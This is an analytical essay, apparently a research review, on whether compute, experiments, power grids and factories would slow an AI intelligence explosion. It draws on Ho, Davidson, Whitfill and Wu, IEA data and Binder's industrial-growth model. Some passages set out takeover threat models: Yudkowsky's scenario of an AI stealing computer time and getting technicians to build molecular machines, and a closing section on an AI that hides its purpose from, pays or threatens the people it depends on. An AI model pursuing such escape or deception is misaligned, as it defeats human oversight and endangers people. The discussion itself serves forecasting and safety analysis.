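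Faster progress from the same research means a higher *r*. Ho expected the correction to raise estimates several-fold, but going from threefold to tenfold progress should only roughly double *r* if research effort grew at the same rate. This is because *r* compares growth rates, and a tenfold increase is about two threefold increases in a row. Doubling *r* would still lift most of Eth and Davidson's range above 1.

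Ho also found a reason to lower it. Some innovations save more computing power the more a developer uses, so part of the apparent progress in research may just come from bigger training runs. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of the progress. But Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

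In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Dividing all that progress by the number of AI researchers credits them with work that others did in gathering and cleaning text. An AI improving itself would have to do that work too, or find a substitute for it.

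Ho writes that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and they still do after his own corrections. He came to think a software-only explosion was less likely than he had previously believed, because he expects computing power to be a strong constraint. He still gave roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating AI research.

### How much a better AI adds to research

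The formula *p* = 2 − 1/*r* assumes that doubling the software doubles the research effort. This might be true once AI does all the work, but people still do part of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much better software increases research effort.

Their model is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the result is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding them. At exactly 1, growth is exponential,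 a case they call a "knife-edge".

They could estimate two of the links. The return to research, which is essentially *r*, came out at 1, because algorithms had been improving about threefold a year while research staff and chips had also been roughly tripling. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about four and a half points to Epoch's index of AI capabilities. There is almost no evidence on the remaining link, which is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort, but they calculated that the loop sustains itself if the increase is at least 15%.

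For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point rise between an Anthropic model from February 2025 and a recent one. They think the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic engineers reported from using AI is very likely too high, but even if it is right, each point raised productivity by only about 9%. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

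The answer depends heavily on the return to research, which was based on the older threefold estimate of progress. Ho's tenfold figure would raise that return from 1 to about 2.1. In this table, any loop above 1 sustains itself.

| How much AI adds to research | Loop strength if software improves 3-fold a year | If 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the productivity over the 16 points | 0.28 | 0.59 |
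| Four times the productivity | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles whenever software does | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The tenfold column probably overstates the return, because it pairs a recent estimate of progress with older figures for effort. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, one disputed input is enough to move today's AI from well below the threshold to just above it. In the bottom row, Eth and Davidson's case of full automation, the threefold figure puts the loop exactly at the threshold of 1. The exact match is a coincidence of round numbers, but these inputs still put the result near 1.

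In a July research note about the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called their calibration "very loose". They thought the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold is also far from a flatline. If twice the research effort finds improvements twice as fast, the central figure of 0.56 gives a *p* of about 0.56. If companies then stopped adding people and chips tomorrow, software would at first keep tripling every year, or doubling every seven or eight months. After ten years a doubling would take a little under four years, and after about thirty years it would take ten. So the best available estimate of how today's AI would develop on its own puts it inside the keyhole.

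It won't necessarily stay there, because *p* is not constant. Cunningham and colleagues think the links are getting stronger. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that gradually strengthens can start below 1 and rise above it.

*p* can also fall back. AI may help with only some of the work, such as speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as fast. Likewise, if a training run has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them almost free, the run costs about half as much and then stops getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and think uneven help of this kind is likely to cause such spurts. During a spurt *p* could be well above 1, and afterwards progress would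 depend again on the part that AI had not learned to improve.

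## Whether software can improve without more chips

An AI that could keep improving on the chips it already had would avoid the wait that Goetz expected, so supply chains would not hold it to a human pace. In this "software-only explosion", progress would accelerate through better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stayed fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this route because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

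A fixed stock of chips can still run short, however. AI research consists largely of trying things out, and every trial occupies chips.

### Where research uses chips

Suppose a researcher thinks of a better way to filter the text an AI learns from. The idea has to pass through several steps before it improves the AI that does the next round of research.

| Step | Chips needed | What sets the time it takes |
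|---|---|---|
| Have the idea | Few, or none if a person has it | Speed of thought |
| Write the code | Few | Speed of programming |
| Train small models with and without the new filter | Some | Length of the test runs |
| Repeat the test on larger models | Many | Length of the runs, and the queue for chips |
| Train the new AI | A large share of the stock | The training run, which can last three months or more |
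| Put the new AI to work on research | Depends on the number of copies | Almost nothing |

Faster thinking shortens the first two steps, but the middle steps use most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Companies repeat their tests on larger models because many ideas that work on small models fail on big ones. Other ideas fail on small models but work on big ones. Anson Ho points out in his review for Epoch AI that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

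The amount of thinking, by contrast, could grow enormously without any new chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research, so the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. It also assumes that the company uses all of those chips to run AI researchers, which would leave none for their experiments.

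### Substitutes and complements

How much would all that extra thinking help if the number of chips for experiments stayed the same? Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula for the output that a given combination of inputs yields. The usual choice here is

*Y* = [½*K^ρ* + ½*L^ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *Y* is the pace of research. All three equal 1 today. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is a simplification. *ρ* determines how well one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). In this formula, the elasticity stays the same however much of each input there is.

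Two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. For example, a shop can serve the same customers with fewer cashiers if it has more self-service tills. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1, as with lorries and drivers. A firm with ten lorries would deliver very few extra parcels by hiring a thousand drivers.

Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays at 1. If the elasticity is 2, *ρ* is ½ and the formula averages square roots. The square roots of 1 and 1,000 are 1 and 31.6, which average 16.3, and squaring that gives a pace 266 times today's. If the elasticity is ½, *ρ* is −1 and the formula averages reciprocals. The reciprocals are 1 and 0.001, which average 0.5005, and taking the reciprocal of that gives a pace 1.998 times today's. More labour can only shrink the 0.001, so research can never go more than twice as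 fast as today, however many AIs there are or however clever they become.

| Elasticity | Pace if labour doubles | Grows a thousandfold | Grows a millionfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Only a low ceiling on the speed of research would keep it at a human pace, as is also true of the limits set by tasks that only people can do. With a ceiling of 32 times the human pace, a decade's worth of research could take less than four months. The pace would then fall, because ideas get harder to find and extra labour no longer makes up for it, but much could happen before that.

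### Evidence from four companies' budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering years between 2014 and 2024. For each record, they estimated the company's staff, wages and computing power, and the price of renting chips.

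Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper, a company buys more of them. If chips can replace staff, it buys so many more that chips take up a growing share of the budget. If it needs staff and chips together, wages take up a growing share instead, because staff are now more expensive relative to chips.

Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. On this evidence, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes and a software-only explosion is plausible.

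Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest training runs. Models had grown so quickly that each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips had become cheaper. The same growth in spending on chips now looked like companies paying more for something they couldn't do without. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

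So the same 27 records imply either a possible explosion or an almost complete bottleneck, depending on whether researchers need computing power or large experiments. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the bottleneck is real, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, and human researchers could eventually have set one off without help from AI. They find this "fairly implausible".

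The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate for experiments, though the two figures may count different things. The method uses only changes, so a wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant. But a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the second estimate depends on an input that never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong", and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

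Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which imposes no ceiling, could prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research, between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that, if nothing else held research back, these values would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates leave out compute. At an elasticity of 1, extra labour without extra compute counts only in proportion to labour's weight in the formula. If labour and compute have equal weights, the estimates fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about a third for researchers' share of the cost of developing models. Using that share as labour's weight would lower the estimates to between 0.4 and 0.63. An explosion would then require *r* to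 be much higher than Chan and colleagues estimate, which it might be if their estimates miss gains in ability.

### Davidson's reply

Sceptics took their elasticities from other industries. Researchers at Epoch used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies that AI research on a fixed stock of chips could never speed up more than about sixfold. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research.

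These estimates mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by only about a factor of two. In the first column of the table, where labour doubles, elasticities of 2 and 0.5 give results within about 10% of each other. The much larger differences further along the rows come from applying the formula far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of average.

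The elasticity also depends on how much time there is to adapt. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't do much with the extra workers in the first year, but over decades its owners can redesign the work around them, so long-run estimates of the elasticity are closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

Davidson's most interesting argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with the labour. The obvious objection, included in Whitfill and Wu's second version, is that better software also makes the largest training runs more efficient, so a company that must test its ideas near that size can't run any more tests than before. Davidson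 replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of such tests the world can run has fallen, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow.

That is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier tests. It is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because researchers' total computing power grew throughout the decade. The disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and think better methods could plausibly extend this, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

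Davidson adds that an AI needs only one route to improvement that avoids heavy experiments, such as better tools around an existing model or more careful experimental design. He also finds ceilings below 10 implausible, based on discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His intuition about the right number is also hard to check.

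Davidson concludes that the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1, so compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. In the table, however, the results for these two values differ by a factor of three after a thousandfold increase in labour. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. Ho's estimate of 15% falls within this range, although Ho and Davidson disagree about how much compute constrains research.

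### Simulating the explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) bases a forecast on this view. The forecast starts with a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute then stays fixed while the AIs improve their own software.

The simulation draws four inputs at random from ranges that Davidson and his co-authors chose, and repeats this many times.

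| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace for each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happens in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress does. The figures for four months are about 40% and 10%. The paper assumes that half of recent progress came from extra compute, so getting three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements at the usual rate.

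The middle values lead to a burst of progress more than runaway acceleration. An eightfold speed-up cuts software's doubling time from three months to about eleven days, but the next doubling takes only about 3% less time. In the model, *r* also falls steadily as software approaches its limit. About a sixth of the way there, *r* drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. Most of the acceleration comes from the company switching on its automated researchers, and rather little from the feedback Yudkowsky emphasised.

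Much depends on the immediate speed-up, because doubling it makes everything in the model happen twice as fast. One source for the estimate is a survey of five researchers, who guessed that AI progress overall would go 2 to 20 times as fast. When the interviewers asked about individual causes of the speed-up and combined the answers, the average rose from 5 to 14. The estimates of how far software could improve are even rougher. The paper's estimate for fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning is "Maybe 3-30X". The paper warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and says that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

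One reader complained that this warning wasn't enough, because equations and thousands of random draws make a forecast look better supported than it is. The reader asked why the brain's way of learning should leave room for a 30-fold improvement and not a three-million-fold one. Davidson answered that the model is only a few lines long, and that writing it down lets critics change any guess and see how the results change. When he tried a much higher limit on software improvement, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The objection therefore weakens the forecast of an extreme explosion much more than the forecast of a moderate one.

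The simulation also assumes an elasticity of 1, which is less visible but may matter more, because its probabilities then apply to a world in which compute puts no ceiling on research speed. Yet if 900 times the labour makes research only eight times as fast, the formula with equal weights would also fit an elasticity of 0.8, which limits research to 16 times its original speed. AIs duplicating one another's work could explain the modest speed-up equally well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a more recent model, acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves a full account of it to later research.

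### Waiting for training runs

A company with unlimited chips would still have to wait for each training run to finish. If each new AI takes three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly the AIs work between runs. Each generation might be a large advance on the last, but AI could not go from human level to superintelligence in a weekend this way.

Companies can shorten training runs by giving up some of the gain in capability. When software becomes twice as efficient, they can train a better model in the same three months or an equally good one in half the time. Seven doublings devoted entirely to speed would cut a 90-day run to about 17 hours, but the resulting model would be no more capable than the original. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, seven doublings would take around two years.

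Forethought tested a compromise in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If software would otherwise have doubled five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, because the extra doubling is used to shorten training runs. This barely changed the probabilities. But the variant assumes that runs can keep getting shorter, and some training steps have to happen in sequence on hardware with limited speed.

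Developers can also improve a model after training it, by giving it more practice or better tools. If these improvements alone could sustain the loop, as prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction in a runaway reactor, the three-month training runs would no longer limit its speed. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go, and that direct evidence on such delays is lacking.

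### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Ho's most direct evidence that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute for the same result in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, and a twenty-sixth as much in runs thirty times as large. Extrapolating to runs of 10²³ calculations, the researchers estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from the transformer and later improvements. Most of that gain came from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

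AIs with a fixed stock of chips would have to find new ideas that help at their current scale. Ho suspects such ideas are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. Ho also observes that models improved in the year before his review though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than size does. Human researchers' failure to find an idea is weaker evidence of what millions of AIs would find.

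### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then measure each team's progress. If the two inputs are complements, teams with extra staff but no extra chips should gain little. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people. A survey would be cheaper still: companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

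Ho would like researchers to repeat the comparisons of old and new designs in much larger training runs, while also accounting for better data. Patel and Han's experiments have begun to account for better data, using small models.

There are a few early results on whether chips limit AIs that do research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex eight research topics, with three attempts at each, and moved it to much more powerful chips. The average score for its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that poor experimental design was holding the agent back. The scores came from an automatic reviewer, a kind the study found too generous to papers by AIs. A researcher that designs bad experiments will also gain little from better chips, so the result doesn't tell us whether chips would limit a good one.

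*MLS-Bench* (2026) tests this more directly. It gave five AI agents a computing budget equal to two full training runs of a small language model, and let them divide it among experiments of different sizes before submitting a final design. The agents struggled to choose informative experiments or to learn from the results which ideas would work at a larger size. Both studies date from May 2026 and used weaker models than today's. Repeating the *MLS-Bench* test with each new model would show whether AIs are learning to choose a few informative experiments, which is the skill that would let labour substitute for chips.

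## Whether AI would have to wait for factories, laboratories and suppliers

An AI that learned to do good research on a fixed stock of chips would still eventually have a use for more chips, and for instruments to measure things nobody has measured yet. Goetz thought people would have to build its parts. If he was right, even a very fast AI could spend much of its time waiting for them.

### Fast minds and slow instruments

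Yudkowsky took this objection seriously in 2013. Sensors and machines had generally improved more slowly than computers. If that continued, AI researchers running on ever faster chips would soon be waiting for clumsy robot hands to finish each experiment. Particle physicists already wait for new accelerators, and he thought that doubling the speed of every astronomer's mind would just make them more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. Mathematicians need almost no equipment, so they have little to wait for.

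He replied that instruments are slow partly because scientists think slowly. Human researchers can't be given faster brains, so a laboratory gains little from a machine that produces results faster than its staff can think about them. If thinking became fast and cheap, instruments would become the bottleneck, and investors would fund faster ones. As evidence that thinking is usually the limit today, he pointed out that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If equipment were the limit, someone would keep it running overnight, as physicists and astronomers do.

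This is good evidence about research at human speed, but it suggests there is little spare laboratory time for a faster AI to use. A laboratory that opens for 40 of the 168 hours in a week could produce about four times as many results by never closing. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than the staff would use up that extra capacity almost immediately and then have to wait for experiments to finish. Some of the closed hours are also already in use, since cell cultures keep growing after everyone has gone home.

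Building new instruments also takes much longer than writing new software. Yudkowsky compared this wait to Fermi's delayed neutrons, but expected it to look short from outside. He preferred to picture a fast mind without hands as a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue, as people tend to. The civilisation's members would draw every possible conclusion from their data and plan each experiment to get them faster tools. In a footnote, he imagined an AI that conquered the world in four days complaining that it had waited twenty thousand subjective years for some proteins to arrive in the post.

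The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make a similar case for research in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AIs could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and studying the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if research required only thinking, a 1,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce more than a century's worth of technology. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which they expect AI to exceed comfortably.

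The extra factor of ten is a guess, and it assumes that enough thought can always make up for missing experiments. If thought and experiments are complements, like drivers and lorries, a shortage of experiments limits progress however much thought is added. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the overall pace of technology is an average across fields, so computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials stayed slow. That is true, but it is little help to an AI that needs more hardware, which depends on chipmaking, power and robotics.

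### The shortcut through proteins

An AI might avoid most of this waiting if it could design molecular machines by thought alone. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, this happens in five steps:

1. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on existing computers until those gains run out.
2. By then it is clever enough to predict the shape into which any protein will fold.
3. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours.
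4. It uses these proteins to build better versions of the ribosome, the machine with which living cells assemble proteins.
5. These molecular factories build more advanced machinery, including much faster processors.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, people take part only as technicians filling an order. He granted that even a superintelligence might need a while to make advanced tools in the thirteenth century. But modern laboratories can already synthesise proteins, and scientists have collected vast amounts of data. He thought that if an AI could solve protein structure prediction by pure thought, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter".

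The second step has since happened without the first. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, work that in some ways would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. Molecular manufacturing has not followed. MacAskill and Moorhouse still treat it as a future technology, but they are confident that at least some kinds are possible because living cells already build things molecule by molecule.

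So predicting a protein's shape was not the last big obstacle, at least for people. To build a molecular factory, they would have to work in the other direction, starting with a job and designing a protein to do it, and then get many such parts to fit together and keep working. AlphaFold 2 also depended on experiments, because DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. That partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that a clever enough AI would find plenty of useful data already available, although people had to do the experiments that produced it.

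However, the test leaves out the most important part of his scenario. He imagined that the AI that solved protein folding could also do everything else, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts structures and human scientists have to do the rest. We have therefore learned how quickly people can exploit the breakthrough. A superintelligence might be far quicker, but it might also find that the remaining steps need many rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before. With a three-day wait for each order of proteins, a hundred rounds would take about ten months, however fast the AI could think. Nobody knows how many rounds it would need. AlphaFold's history is a reason to doubt that the number is close to zero, but it doesn't show whether it is ten or ten thousand.

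In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation for why AlphaFold 2 had not changed much in the real world, even though he thought it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He said the remaining delay, as with vaccines, was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", and he expected this to continue until an AI was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy.

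That is a good explanation of why vaccines take so long but a poor one of why nobody has built a molecular factory, since laboratories don't usually need a regulator's approval to assemble a few new molecules in a test tube. It also supports much of Goetz's argument, because any AI below Yudkowsky's threshold would still have to wait for regulators.

### What ordinary construction takes

Without a molecular shortcut, an AI would have to grow through the slow supply chains that companies use now. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. The chips then need a building, a power supply and a connection to the grid.

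The table combines figures from two summaries of reports by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. *The IEA Weighs in* is a newsletter on the agency's spring 2026 report, and Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* (2026) is an Italian magazine article about the IEA's November *World Energy Outlook*.

| What an AI's owners would wait for | Typical time | Source |
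|---|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Electrical transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A data centre | 2–3 years | Panorama |
| A high-voltage line or new substation | 4–6 years | Panorama |
| A gas turbine | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A planned expansion of the grid | 10–15 years | Panorama |

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* estimates that some of the largest data centres take one to five years to build, and that work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer. A company can therefore finish a data centre years before connecting it to the grid. Worldwide, projects with a capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) are waiting for a grid connection, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, although many are wind farms, solar farms and batteries. The world's data centres have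 a total capacity of about 120 GW.

In the *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA lists shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as further limits on the industry, and expects them to last for some years. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that companies in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas have planned far more data centres than local grids could supply at peak demand. The agency says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

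Construction is still fast by ordinary standards. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres, and Asianet Newsable reports that their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW. That is a doubling about every seven months, but from a base of only about 1.7 GW. When all 93 are finished, they will have about 50 GW, less than three times their current capacity. Across all data centres, the IEA expects the next doubling to take until the end of the decade.

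These figures allow a rough check on Yudkowsky's claim that investment would flow to whatever was slowing an AI down. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the IEA, reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. The IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026, but its forecast of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 has hardly changed in a year. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes this to "real-world speed bumps" in the supply of energy and technology.

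So far, much of the extra money has lengthened the queues for equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. According to Panorama, transformers that once arrived within six to twelve months now take two to four years. Some American developers hope to avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but the IEA calculates that they would need 30% to 70% more generating equipment than their demand alone requires, and turbines are already scarce. The IEA thinks new investment could ease the shortages and allow faster growth after 2030. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right about where the money would go, but it takes around five years to produce more equipment.

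An AI might still wait less than the table implies. Part of the three-year wait for a transformer is a queue, and a rich enough buyer could pay for somebody else's place in it. That would speed up one AI project without adding to the world's supply. AI also needs less energy for each task than it used to, and the IEA estimates that the amount has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a company whose power supply didn't grow for two years could do a hundred times as many tasks by the end, provided it could get the newer chips that account for part of the gain.

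### Machines that build machines

All of these delays arise when people do the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to change that in what they call an industrial explosion. As in Hanson's forecast, machines would replace the workers whose numbers now limit growth, so mines, factories and power stations could be used to build more of the same.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general dexterity of current robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". But a surgical robot with a human operator can peel a quail's egg without tearing the membrane, so the hardware can already do delicate work, and better AI could control it. They expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, as happened with solar panels, which have become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976. They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. After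 that, they think output could double every few years, or even every few months.

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe a stage in which AIs direct human workers, before robots take over the physical work. They argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If "a few" means three, output would double every eleven months.

This estimate counts against Goetz's argument, because people would still be doing the manual work. He assumed that an AI that relied on manual workers would have to move at a human pace, which follows only if those workers can't become much more productive. But a tenfold increase seems like a lot to get from better instructions. Skilled engineers already plan most of what happens in a car factory, and better management doesn't make concrete set faster. Some of the increase could come from office workers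 taking up manual work after losing their jobs to AI, though they would need training and somewhere to work.

Davidson and Hadshar's next stage is a fully robotic industry that could copy itself about once a year using today's physical technology. They expect nanotechnology after that, so Yudkowsky's molecular machines would come at the end of the process instead of being a way to skip it. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for output that doubles every week. The argument for such speeds, like Byrnes's comparison with a cyanobacterium, is based on organisms that copy themselves in days or weeks, but their existence doesn't show how long engineers would take to match them.

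The yearly figure has firmer support. Every five years, the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and government statisticians turn the answers into tables of what each industry needs from every other. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced the human workers with robots and chips. He then used a method devised by John von Neumann to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy.

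| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, with as much output as possible reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 |
| Starting from today's economy | several years for the first doubling |

The economy in this model grows so fast because it reinvests so much of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Far more could go into expansion if robots staffed the new factories. The robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder found that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much.

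The tables show what it takes to copy an industry, but not whether robots could do the work. Binder assumes robots could do it, once AI can do every job that people do remotely. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines have long been good enough when someone competent controls them. He answers the weak-links objection by arguing that displaced workers would move to the tasks that still needed people, as they do in Clancy's model. If one task in twenty still needed people, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, provided those who moved could do the task competently.

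The last row of the table matters most for the human timescale. The economy has hardly any autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so in Binder's model the first years would be spent building them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. He expects a boom in which investors bid against each other for equipment and construction workers, and factories possibly employ more people than before.

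Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, funded by some of the richest companies in the world, and suppliers already couldn't keep up. Binder's model requires the whole electricity system to grow slightly faster than that, because doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. An AI that could do any mental work might manage this, but growth seems more likely to fall behind his schedule than to run ahead of it. Even on schedule, people would see several years of physical growth at a pace they could follow after such an AI arrived. Goetz asked about the first year or decade, and for ordinary industry the case for an industrial explosion is mostly consistent with his view.

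### Needing people and obeying them

An AI could need human hands for years in order to grow, and still escape human control long before it had replaced them.

One view is that people are protected as long as AI needs their labour. An AI without robots runs in buildings that people power, cool and repair. If it turned against them, it would soon lose electricity, and its chips would wear out within some years. It would have a strong reason to keep people alive and cooperative until it had built something to replace them. It could hardly build the replacement in secret, since the IEA can count large data centres from satellite images. Binder argues that governments became accountable partly because they needed their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, and that rulers with oil wells can more easily ignore the public. He is writing about states, but the same reasoning suggests that people would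 have some leverage over an AI while it needed their labour.

The opposing view is that an AI could need people and still rule them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even a dictator needs supporters, who might desert. But many dictators have stayed in power for decades while relying on others to run their power stations. An AI could pay people, threaten them or hide its purpose from them. The technicians in Yudkowsky's protein scenario do what the AI needs while believing they are serving a customer.

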